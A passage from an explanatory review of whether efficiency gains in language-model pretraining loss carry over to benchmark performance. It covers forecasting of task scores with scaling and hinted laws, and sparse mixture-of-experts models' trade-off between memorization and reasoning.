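The common curve is good evidence that one kind of efficiency gain, the better balance of model size and training text behind Chinchilla, carries over to task scores. It does not show that a model with a new architecture or optimizer would stay on the curve. Du and colleagues note that they did not test sparse models, non-transformer designs or other optimizers. They also tested models only by prompting, and other researchers have found that larger models can transfer better at equal loss after fine-tuning.

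The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer, because losses measured with others are not comparable. Readers therefore can't use it to judge from another model's published loss whether that model should be able to solve exam questions.

Experiments with a fixed recipe also do not show whether a new method's efficiency gain counts fully towards such a threshold. If the method lowers the loss mainly on tokens that have little to do with the task, the model may have to reach a lower loss before the ability appears.

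### Changing the corpus

In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) kept one architecture and changed the data. They trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six corpora ranging from general web text to mathematics and program code. They then trained one 3.3-billion-parameter model on each corpus, using about 20 times the compute of the largest earlier runs, to test whether their fitted curves still held.

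Their measure of ability was the task loss, the loss measured only on the correct answers of a benchmark. For models trained on one corpus, the task loss followed the pretraining loss L along a shifted power law:

task loss ≈ K × (L − E)^κ + E_task

E is the irreducible loss on the corpus, and E_task is the task loss that would remain for an ideal model trained on that corpus. K and κ are fitted constants that depend on the corpus and the task.

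For benchmarks, κ was usually below 1, so the same reduction in pretraining loss lowers the task loss more as the pretraining loss approaches its floor. For example, with K = 1 and κ = 0.5, lowering the reducible loss from 1.0 to 0.9 nats lowers the task loss by 0.05, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the task loss by 0.13. The small absolute reductions in pretraining loss available to large models may therefore improve benchmark performance more than they appear to.

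The curves differed between corpora. Models trained on FineWeb, a web corpus with little code, improved less and less at predicting code as their FineWeb loss fell. According to the fitted curves, even an ideal model trained on such text would predict code much worse than a model trained on code. As a simple baseline, Brandfonbrener and colleagues assumed that a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on another corpus would have the same task loss as one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. The resulting predictions were off by 9% on average for HellaSwag and by 25% for ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions.

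Their best predictions, which used the loss relationships and eight small runs on the new corpus, reduced these errors to 1.2% and 10%. The ARC-Easy predictions are still far too imprecise to detect a loss difference of 1% or less, which is what a threefold efficiency gain might produce in a large model.

Smooth task-loss curves are consistent with the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers can rise together long before a model starts to choose correctly.

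### Changing the architecture, tokenizer and optimizer settings

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether the curve stays the same when the training recipe changes. The researchers plotted loss on test tasks against loss on general text for more than 6,000 checkpoints, changed one part of the recipe at a time, and checked whether the curve changed. The models they trained mostly had about 420 million parameters, and they were trained on up to 8.4 billion tokens. The study also included published models from other groups.

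Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect once losses were converted to bits per byte. Replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba, a recurrent design that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory, had a slight effect. Model size, context length and optimizer settings made almost no difference.

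Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared individual Mamba and Llama models, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. The table shows their larger pairs, with 417 to 421 million parameters. None of these models were trained on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. The last three columns show task losses.

| Training corpus | Design | Loss on held-out text from that corpus | Loss on RefinedWeb | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
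|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.77 | 3.01 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.74 | 3.02 | 5.73 | 2.24 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.76 | 3.23 | 6.07 | 4.51 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 2.75 | 3.77 | 3.26 | 5.96 | 4.46 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.85 | 2.94 | 6.34 | 5.04 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | Llama | 3.17 | 3.82 | 2.95 | 6.25 | 5.33 |

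The two designs reached the same loss on each corpus, to two decimal places, and their HellaSwag losses differed by at most 0.03. The effect of data is clearest in two Mamba models, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on the Pile. Their losses are almost identical on RefinedWeb, at 3.77 and 3.76 respectively, but are 2.14 and 4.51 on MMLU. Equal loss on a neutral text is therefore a poor guide to two models' relative abilities if their training data differ.

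The two architectures match less closely on some tasks. Mamba's ARC-Easy loss was 0.46 lower than Llama's after training on FineWeb-Edu, but slightly higher after training on the other two corpora. There are too few pairs of models to show whether this reversal is noise or the architectures learn different things from different data.

These results cover only a few architectures and optimizer settings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried two learning rates, two schedules and two values of weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. They also tried the Adam optimizer but excluded those runs because they generally failed to converge, so every optimizer result comes from AdamW. They tested ordinary transformers and Mamba, but no models with sparse experts or repeated layers. They argue that other architectures are unlikely to change the relation, which goes further than their evidence.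 They also mention a method of gradually adding layers that does change how perplexity translates into accuracy.

### Further support and some exceptions

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the relation between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence". In their account, the training data determine a curve of abilities, a model's loss determines its position on the curve, and the scaling law determines how much compute it takes to get there. An architecture with a better scaling law would then reach every ability with less compute. They plotted task results for models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, including randomly sampled variants of the Llama design, all trained on FineWeb-Edu. On each task, the models followed a single curve, although some curves were noisy and some did not rise steadily as the loss fell. Because the models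 are so small, these results provide little evidence about harder abilities.

Training repeatedly on the same documents, or on rewritten versions of them, also seems to preserve the relation between loss and accuracy. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters and expanded the corpus either by repeating it or by having another model paraphrase it as questions, tables and similar formats. Average accuracy on five reading and language tasks followed one curve against validation loss in bits per byte. The paraphrases came from the same documents, so this result fits the earlier findings on data if the content of the corpus is what matters.

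In another small-scale test, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) selected training methods by validation loss alone and ran the benchmarks only at the end, so the benchmark results could not have influenced the selection. This makes it a fairer test than a comparison made after the fact. On three easy science and common-sense benchmarks, the best combination of several models beat the best ordinary model by more than 9% on average.

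There are exceptions even when the data stay the same. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide transformer with 64 layers and a narrow one with 256, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks. Some optimizer settings may matter too. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes models that differed only in weight decay and had similar losses but different downstream performance.

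### Which abilities the tests covered

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used eleven multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and exam knowledge, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues used nine similar ones. Both teams measured only the loss on the correct answer. This loss can fall even when a model still cannot do the task. For example, Mamba's loss on ARC Challenge followed the fitted curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance. Two designs with the same task loss may still differ in how often they choose or write the right answer.

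Du and colleagues required written answers on the trivia and arithmetic benchmarks, but only for models trained with a fixed recipe. Qin and colleagues included GSM8K and the programming benchmark HumanEval, but their models were too weak to solve the problems, so the researchers measured how well each model predicted a reference solution. A model can improve at this by learning the usual style and layout of Python, even if it can't write a program that runs. None of these teams scored programs by running them or tested long tasks in which a model must act, observe the result and correct its own mistakes.

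## Forecasting benchmark scores before a large training run

Before a developer commits to a very expensive training run, it wants to know what benchmark scores the model will get. Forecasts of pretraining loss are often accurate, but forecasting scores also requires predicting how loss translates into ability. An efficiency gain measured in loss helps users only if it translates into ability too. The track record of score forecasts is therefore evidence of how reliable that relationship is, although much of the evidence comes from models that share a training recipe.

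### Two fitted curves

Most forecasts of this kind have two stages:

1. Train small models with different amounts of compute, measure the task loss of each, and fit a power law that gives task loss as a function of compute.
2. Measure the accuracy of the same models, and fit an S-shaped curve that gives accuracy as a function of task loss.
3. Use the first curve to predict the large model's task loss, and the second to convert this into a score.

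With C for training compute, the two curves are

task loss = E + A/C^α

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k × (task loss − m)))

The second curve starts at the guessing level b, rises most steeply when the task loss equals m, and levels off at b + a. The constant k sets how steep the rise is. All the constants depend on the benchmark.

Meta used a version of this method in 2024 to forecast the score of its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. For the first stage, it trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6×10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, and fitted a linear relation between compute and the normalised loss on the correct answers. For the second stage, it added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute and so extended the curve to higher scores. The final run took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, about 3,800 times as much as the largest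 small run. The forecast was slightly too low.

Llama 2 had a different data mix and tokenizer from Llama 3, so Meta was assuming that the same curve related task loss to accuracy in both generations. The forecast's success gives that assumption some support, but the two generations had similar architectures, and the forecast covered only one multiple-choice benchmark.

OpenAI had earlier forecast GPT-4's performance on the programming benchmark HumanEval. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of a model's programs that pass the tests) and extrapolated from models trained with a thousand times less compute. The average followed a smooth trend, but on some problems larger models did worse than smaller ones.

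### How far the forecasts can be trusted

The academic work that followed was encouraging at first. According to Krajewski and colleagues, Gadre and colleagues found in 2024 that the logarithm of average error across many benchmarks was nearly linear in validation loss. In the same year, Bhagia and colleagues forecast scores well from a "ladder" of small models, but only for benchmarks on which a model ranks a fixed list of answers. Their method uses the probability of the correct answer as its task loss, and a suitable loss is less obvious for a program that can be written in many correct ways.

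Only a minority of scaling laws for individual tasks extrapolate reliably, according to a 2025 paper by Lourie, Hu and Cho cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026).

One cause is that errors in the first stage grow in the second. Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the task loss falls by 0.2 nats, on a curve that runs from 0 to 100%. If the predicted task loss is wrong by 0.01 nats, the accuracy forecast moves by 0.4 points for a model that scores 2% and by 5.5 points for one that scores 50%. Forecasts are therefore least certain for a model whose accuracy is midway through the rise, which is often the model a developer most wants to know about.

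Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, avoid the intermediate loss altogether. Their direct law relates accuracy Q to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale Q so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. The law has no floor like the irreducible loss, because a model with unlimited compute could in principle answer every question correctly. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters, and mostly used a token–parameter ratio (training tokens per parameter) of 20 to fit this law. To test it, they fitted the constants to runs of up to 6×10²¹ FLOP and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger.

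The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over twelve benchmarks, including 1.7 points on HumanEval, 2.6 on TriviaQA, 3.0 on HellaSwag and 5.6 on GSM8K. A more flexible formula, which allows a bend in the curve, had a slightly higher average error of 2.5 points. Krajewski and colleagues also report that the direct law extrapolates better than the two-stage method, and attribute the difference to the accumulation of errors.

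They then extended the law to other token–parameter ratios by giving model size N and training tokens D separate terms, as in the Hoffmann formula for loss:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

The error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included the largest models and those trained on the most tokens per parameter (160). Accuracy can follow size and data as regularly as loss does, at least within one recipe and over a modest range of compute. However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy to be useful.

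### The average loss leaves information out

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, doubt that any simple formula can fit every task, since scores level off on some tasks and fall on others as models grow. They instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to make the forecast. NeuNeu predicts a model's accuracy for the rest of a training run from its accuracy over the first 20% and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 individual pieces of validation text. They trained NeuNeu on data from 144 runs, covering six model sizes of up to 1 billion parameters and 24 corpora.

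On 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted to each task. The curves had the advantage of using the true validation loss at every later point in the run, so all of their error came from converting loss to accuracy. NeuNeu used early scores from the run it was forecasting, so it can help decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one.

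Hu and colleagues compared the full version of NeuNeu, which received the probability of each token in the validation text, with two others. One received only the average probability, and the other received no information about probabilities. On eight of the ten standard benchmarks they list, the version without probabilities had lower error than the version with the average. The full version beat both. How loss is spread across individual tokens, which the average hides, therefore seems to help predict scores.

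### Hints for models that score zero

All of these methods have trouble when every small model fails the benchmark. In an invented example, a developer fits an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100% to the scores of two models, trained with 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP. If they score 0.8% and 1.2%, the curve predicts 4% at 10²³ FLOP. If they score 0.5% and 1.5%, it predicts 30%. Each model's score differs by only 0.3 percentage points between the two cases, which is less than one question on a 256-question test.

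van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with this by making the benchmark easier in small steps. They give each model some help with every problem, at a hint level H, where H = 0 is the original benchmark. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. H is the fraction shown, and the solution leaves out the final answer.
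- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random selection of its words. H is the fraction left visible.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence every token. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the tested model and samples the next token from the result.

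Hints reveal differences between weak models that otherwise score the same. Without hints, models in the main experiment scored close to zero on GSM8K until training compute reached about 10²² FLOP. When masking left half the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9×10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%. Each model's accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level H, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones at the same level.

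More help had much the same effect as more compute. This allowed van Adrichem and colleagues to describe both with one formula, in which c is the base-10 logarithm of training compute:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁c + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A and B are the curve's upper and lower limits, and F is a floor that keeps accuracy constant until the curve rises above it. The β constants set how much compute and hints contribute. To forecast a larger model's unhinted score, the researchers fit all six constants to the small models at every hint level, then substitute the larger model's compute and H = 0.

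The ratio β₂/β₁ gives the rate at which hints and compute substitute for each other. Suppose a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP needs a hint level of 0.8 to reach 25%, and one trained with 10²⁰ FLOP needs 0.5. Ten times the compute has replaced 0.3 of the hint. If that rate holds, replacing the remaining 0.5 will take another factor of 10^(0.5/0.3), or about 46, so a model should reach 25% without hints at roughly 5×10²¹ FLOP. This forecast can be made even if neither small model has solved any problems without hints.

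A hint only helps with forecasting if it reveals differences in ability between models that score zero without it. To show this, van Adrichem and colleagues tested a useless hint that replaces the model's answer with the correct one in a fraction H of cases. Accuracy rises smoothly with H, but every model that scores zero without help produces the same line, so the hinted scores add no information about the models. Another form of hint, allowing a model several attempts and counting any success, generally improved on the ordinary forecast but did worse than the average of the truncation and masking forecasts.

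### The Delphi ladder

Their main test used Delphi, a series of base models that the Marin team released for research on scaling. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the model card for one of the models, describes a single recipe that sets every model's size and training settings according to its compute budget. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train. Before that run, Marin registered a forecast of its final loss based on 300 times less compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

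Benchmark scores were harder to forecast because Delphi models trained with less than about 10²¹ FLOP score near chance, even as they assign more probability to the right answers. Marin therefore used models from other developers to fit the curve from task loss to accuracy, much as Meta had used Llama 2.

Van Adrichem and colleagues extended the ladder to twelve budgets from 3×10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, with three random seeds for each budget except the largest. They tried to predict the largest model's GSM8K score, which was 25.9%. Logit mixing gave their best results. The teacher, Meta's fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had the worked solution in its prompt. The table compares the logit-mixing forecast with a plain S-shaped curve through the unhinted scores and with a two-stage forecast.

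| Forecast | Largest model in the fit | Error at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted law, logit mixing | 10²⁰ FLOP | Within 3 points |
| Curve through unhinted scores | About 2×10¹⁹ FLOP (the three smallest budgets) | Too high |
| Curve through unhinted scores | 10²⁰ FLOP | 13 points too low |
| Curve through unhinted scores | 10²² FLOP | 12 points too low |
| Two stages, both fitted to the ladder | Several | 16 to 24 points too low |

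Near-zero scores hardly constrain the plain curve, so its error depends on which models are in the fit. The curve rises too early when fitted to the smallest three models, and too late when the fit includes more of the flat region. Even including models with a tenth of the target's compute did not correct the error.

The two-stage forecast failed for a related reason, predicting almost no improvement. Its first stage used bits per byte on the GSM8K solutions, which does improve in small models, but its second stage, which converts this measure to accuracy, was fitted to accuracy scores near zero. When van Adrichem and colleagues added eleven outside models that could already do GSM8K, the second stage fitted well. The remaining problem in long extrapolations was the first stage, where small errors in bits per byte led to large errors in accuracy. They ran this comparison on the original ten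 budgets with one seed each, so its figures are not exactly comparable with the others in the table.

Using more seeds also made the hinted forecasts much more accurate. Averaged over nine choices of which models to include, the error of logit mixing was 3.3 points with all the seeds and 10.2 points with only the original seed at each budget. The largest error with all the seeds was 6.6 points, when the fitted models had at most 0.03% of the target's compute. A developer who wants an accurate forecast therefore needs repeated small runs as well as the hints.

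Truncation and masking need no teacher, but they were less reliable on Delphi. Models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% under truncation even with the whole solution in the prompt, because they could not use it. Over long extrapolations, one method's forecasts were much too low and the other's much too high, and their average did well partly because the errors cancelled.

The same average also worked on fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, tested on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. In the most extreme case, a plain curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on AIME. It scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across Delphi and these families, the median error was 4.3 points with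 hints and 21 without.

These are good results, but van Adrichem and colleagues chose the formula after seeing that it fit the data, including data from the large models whose performance they later predicted. Marin forecast loss in advance, which was a stricter test. Delphi is the only true ladder in the study, and its target is one model's performance on 256 arithmetic problems. The other families are commercial releases whose members may differ in more than size.

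### Reading ability from an expert's solution

Some developers need to compare existing models rather than predict future ones. Patel and colleagues studied this for 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks of mathematics, science, professional knowledge and competitive programming. They wanted a measurement that would take little compute and rank the models correctly without running the benchmarks.

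One method measures how well each model predicts every step of a solution written by an expert or a strong AI model. It calculates 80 statistics from the model's probabilities, such as how often the solution's next token is the model's first choice, with extra weight on rare tokens or on points where the model is unsure. It then combines the statistics, using weights fitted to some models' scores on some benchmarks, and the combination is tested on benchmarks left out of the fit.

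The resulting ranking had an average Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the true one, while ranking the models by their loss on FineWeb, the general web corpus, gave 0.36. The best single statistic chosen in this way reached only 0.54, but a combination of three reached 0.78. Many models evidently contain information about their ability on hard problems that their loss on web text does not capture.

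The gap is weaker evidence against pretraining loss than it appears, because all 18 models had further training after pretraining, which can change both their abilities and their loss on ordinary text.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that loss had similar limits even when they measured it on worked solutions. They ranked seven models that all scored below 1% on AIME, and a partly overlapping set of seven that scored between 1.7 and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. Ranking by loss gave a Kendall's τ (1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one) of 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on the exam. Ranking by one hinted attempt per problem worked about as well as ranking by five or six unhinted attempts. The models were so close in ability that they would have been hard to rank by any method, but a modest efficiency gain can produce differences just as small.

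### Predictable scores and transferable gains

An accurate forecast can support two claims. The first is that a developer who scales up a known recipe can predict its benchmark scores. The second is that a new recipe follows the old recipe's curve from loss to accuracy. An efficiency gain in loss carries over to tasks only if the second claim is true.

The evidence for the first claim is now fairly strong. The direct law, Delphi and, in part, the Llama 3 forecast support it, and they are consistent with the single curves that Du and colleagues found when they varied only model size and training length. But a recipe with perfectly predictable scores could still produce models that are worse at reasoning than those from another recipe with the same loss. Each recipe would have its own smooth curve, so forecasts made within either one would not reveal the gap.

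A small calculation shows why the second claim matters. Suppose the direct law holds with α = 0.3 and a model trained with the old method scores 40%. Tripling the compute would raise the score to 52%. If a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of three in pretraining loss, a forecaster might also expect it to score 52% with the original compute. That forecast is right only if the new method improves predictions of this benchmark's answers as much as it improves predictions of the average token.

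Tests across recipes give mixed results. Hu and colleagues applied their fitted curves to Pythia and to OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines attention with recurrent layers. The errors were about four times as large as on a new random seed of a familiar recipe, even though the curves again used the true loss as input. This is a serious failure of the assumption of one shared curve, but it can't be attributed to architecture alone, because these models also differed from the earlier ones in training data and size.

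Data is probably part of the explanation. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) forecasts scores for models trained on different mixtures of data. It replaces the single loss in the S-shaped curve with a weighted sum of losses on many kinds of text. Fitting the weights accurately took more than 200 validation sets, but the resulting errors were low on all 14 benchmarks. Loss can still predict ability when the training data change, as long as forecasters measure it on text that reflects the skills in question.

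A direct test of an efficiency method would be to train two model ladders that differ only in that method and compare their accuracy at equal pretraining loss. Hints could reduce the compute needed by revealing differences between models too small to solve the problems unaided. Logit mixing would need care, however, because the teacher has more influence on a model whose own logits are close together. In the Qwen2.5 family, this sometimes made smaller models score higher than larger ones at the same hint level. A new architecture or optimizer that changed how confident a model is could therefore raise or lower its score with hints without changing what it can do alone.

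## Sparse mixture-of-experts models: more knowledge than reasoning

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks. It can have far more parameters than it uses for any one token, and it reaches a given pretraining loss with much less compute than an ordinary model. Several teams have tested whether the extra parameters also help with reasoning or mainly help to store facts. Their results differ partly because some compared models of equal size, some with equal compute, and some with equal loss.

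### How routing works

A layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens into a vector for the current token, and a feed-forward network then processes that vector. The number of entries in the vector is the model's width. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, describe the usual procedure:

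1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix, which gives a score s for each expert.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts their scores into weights that add up to 1, so expert i gets e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(s) over the chosen experts.
4. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs.

If four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0 and k is 2, the first gets a weight of 0.73, the second gets 0.27, and the other two are not used. Developers usually add a term to the training loss that penalises uneven use, because the router could otherwise send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest untrained.

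The total parameters include every expert, while the active parameters are those that process a given token. A layer with 64 experts of 10 million parameters each and k = 2 stores 640 million expert parameters but uses 20 million per token. Training compute depends on the active parameters Nₐ, so it is approximately C = 6NₐD. Doubling the number of experts doubles the stored expert parameters and adds only a little computation for the router, but the hardware must hold all the experts in memory. A model is sparser if a smaller share of its experts is active for each token.

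Extra experts lower the loss because different tokens use different parameters, so the model can store more of its training data. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, measured the effect in models with fewer than 25 million parameters, using three random seeds for each. A model with four experts, two of them active, reached a loss of 1.579. A dense model with the same number of active parameters reached 1.655, and one with the same total number of parameters reached 1.561. The sparse model therefore achieved most of the larger dense model's improvement with roughly the compute of the smaller one. At a larger scale, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models with 2 and 7 billion total parameters beat dense models with equal active parameters by more than 2 points of perplexity.

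### The compute saved at equal loss

For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group trained more than 300 models to measure how the compute-equivalent gain depends on the design. The gain was larger when a smaller share of the experts was active and when the compute budget was larger.

To check their predictions, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters. The sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, had 17.5 billion, of which only 0.85 billion were active. The final training losses differed by about 0.01 nats, and the sparse model used about a seventh of the compute. By the corrected Hoffmann formula, 0.01 nats at this scale corresponds to a difference of roughly a quarter in compute, so the true saving would be between about sixfold and ninefold. The sparse model's loss fell more slowly at first and caught up later,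 so a shorter run would have shown a smaller saving.

### Phone books and shortest paths

Memorization tasks require a model to recall stored information, such as the answer to a trivia question, while reasoning tasks require it to work out the answer from the question, as in a word problem. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained small 12-layer transformers on artificial versions of both. The sparse models had 8 to 64 experts per layer, with two active.

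To test memorization, Jelassi and colleagues trained models on phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries, each pairing a five-letter name with an eight-digit number. They measured a model's capacity as the largest book from which it could recall at least 90% of the numbers exactly. Capacity depended on total parameters, regardless of how many were active. A sparse model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many parameters.

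The reasoning task was to find a shortest path between two points in a 50-point graph that the models had not seen in training. Adding experts improved accuracy only a little. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters, which in this experiment meant the model's width.

A proof for single-layer transformers explains why width might matter. The task is to decide whether a two-step path connects two given points, which requires finding a third point linked to both. Attention has to pack the relevant links into one vector before any expert can act on them. If the vector is too narrow to hold them, adding experts does not help, because they all receive the same incomplete vector. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so a sparse model with 64 experts is only an eighth as wide as a dense model with the same total parameters.

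Memorization has no such bottleneck. The router can divide n examples among K experts, so each stores only about n/K of them. To memorize n arbitrary yes-or-no labels, a dense model needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to n, while a sparse model of fixed width can do it with active parameters roughly proportional to the square root of n.

The proof is a weak guide to real language models because they have dozens of layers and can spread a search over them or write out intermediate steps. The shortest-path experiment is more relevant because it used 12 layers, but it covers only one artificial problem.

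### Models trained on 65 billion tokens

Jelassi and colleagues then trained 20-layer models on two corpora of about 65 billion tokens each, one of educational web pages, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, and the other of mathematics. The sparse models roughly matched dense models with the same total number of parameters on five tests of world knowledge, including TriviaQA, but did worse than them on nine common-sense tests and five mathematics tests.

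The models in this comparison differ in both loss and compute. A sparse model with two of its 64 experts active uses a thirty-second of its expert parameters for each token, whereas the dense model uses all of its parameters and takes far more compute to train. The dense model's better reasoning is therefore unsurprising. The more informative result is that the sparse models kept up on knowledge with much less compute.

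Jelassi and colleagues also compared sparse and dense models at equal validation perplexity, which tests much more directly whether efficiency gains carry over to downstream tasks. The sparse models did better on world knowledge and about equally well on common sense and mathematics. In these experiments, the compute saved at a given loss therefore seems to have carried over fully to reasoning, and knowledge improved by more than the loss would predict.

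Both kinds of model had seen a set of math practice problems once during training, and the sparse models had a larger gap between their accuracy on those problems and on new ones. This suggests that the sparse models relied more on memorized problems, but the comparison was again at equal total parameters.

The division of benchmarks into memorization and reasoning is also rather loose. Nakamura and colleagues class HellaSwag as a memorization task, but it counts as reasoning for Jelassi and colleagues, whose common-sense group includes science questions that require facts as well as inference. Arithmetic word problems and programming are clearer tests of reasoning.

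### When a lower loss brings worse arithmetic

Nakamura and colleagues found a more serious problem by adding experts well beyond the number that helps reasoning. Their 16-layer models had widths of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 and 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2, 4, 8 or 16 were active. They tested fewer combinations at the largest width because of limited resources. They trained every model in the main experiment on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

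With the width and k fixed, adding experts steadily lowered the loss on both training and held-out text. TriviaQA and HellaSwag results improved as that loss fell. The study also measured task loss, the loss on the correct answer, on GSM8K and on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems that tests whether a model's skill is robust. On both, the task loss fell at first and then rose as the pretraining loss continued to fall. GSM8K accuracy likewise improved and then often got worse. Because the task loss also worsened, all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the decline.

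Models with more active parameters did better at reasoning even when their training loss was the same. On the arithmetic benchmarks, they reached a lower minimum task loss, and their performance began to decline only at a lower pretraining loss. At equal loss, performance on TriviaQA and HellaSwag did not depend on active parameters in this way. Changing the number of active experts, k, made little difference unless it also changed the number of active parameters.

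Nakamura and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that reasoning needs a lot of computation per token, which more active parameters provide. The other is that adding experts leaves each one with less of a fixed corpus to train on. With two active experts per token and an even load, each of 8 experts processes about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens, while each of 128 experts processes only about 2 billion. One expert may be enough to store a fact, but a method of calculation has to work in whichever experts the router sends the tokens to.

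GSM8K accuracy peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion total parameters for this corpus. Larger models had too little data per parameter, and smaller ones had too few parameters. TriviaQA and HellaSwag accuracy kept improving as the ratio fell. At the same ratio, models with more active experts reasoned better. Models with 32 layers showed a similar peak, so the pattern does not depend on one depth.

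The same thing happened with programming in separate runs trained on 95 billion tokens of educational Python code and 30 billion of web text. Among models with enough active parameters, sparser ones had lower pretraining loss but solved fewer problems on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. These runs repeated the code four times, and held-out loss did not fall as cleanly for the largest models, so the lower training loss may partly reflect memorized code. The arithmetic result is stronger because held-out loss kept falling in those runs.

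Every model in the main experiment used the same peak learning rate, which may be a weakness. Nakamura and colleagues found that lower learning rates gave better reasoning at equal training loss, but they tested this only on models with 16 experts. They did not check whether models with many more experts would reason better with settings tuned for those models.

### Reinforcement learning and extra samples

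Further training or more attempts per problem might bring out any ability that sparse models had but failed to show. Nakamura and colleagues trained the models on GSM8K with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. In a separate test, they sampled 128 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer.

Both methods raised scores, but accuracy still rose and then fell as experts were added and pretraining loss declined. Reinforcement learning on a different set of mathematics problems gave the same result. Activating more experts only when the model answered questions did not help either. A model trained with two active experts occasionally did better with four on single attempts, but with many attempts it did best with two.

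As the number of samples increased, however, the decline gradually shrank for models with eight active experts and grew for those with two. The researchers also repeated the experiment after removing GSM8K problems and synthetic problems based on them from the pretraining corpus. The original pattern held for single attempts and voting but changed somewhat after reinforcement learning, so it is too early to conclude that reinforcement learning can never close the gap.

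Longer written solutions may help sparse models more than voting does. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen1.5 models on GSM8K. They varied the length of the worked examples in the prompt to make the models write shorter or longer solutions. Accuracy rose with solution length for every model, and the one sparse model gained more per additional word than they would have expected from a dense model with the same number of active parameters. However, the sparse model had more total parameters than such a dense model, and a single model is weak evidence about sparse models in general.

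### Evidence that sparse models can reason well

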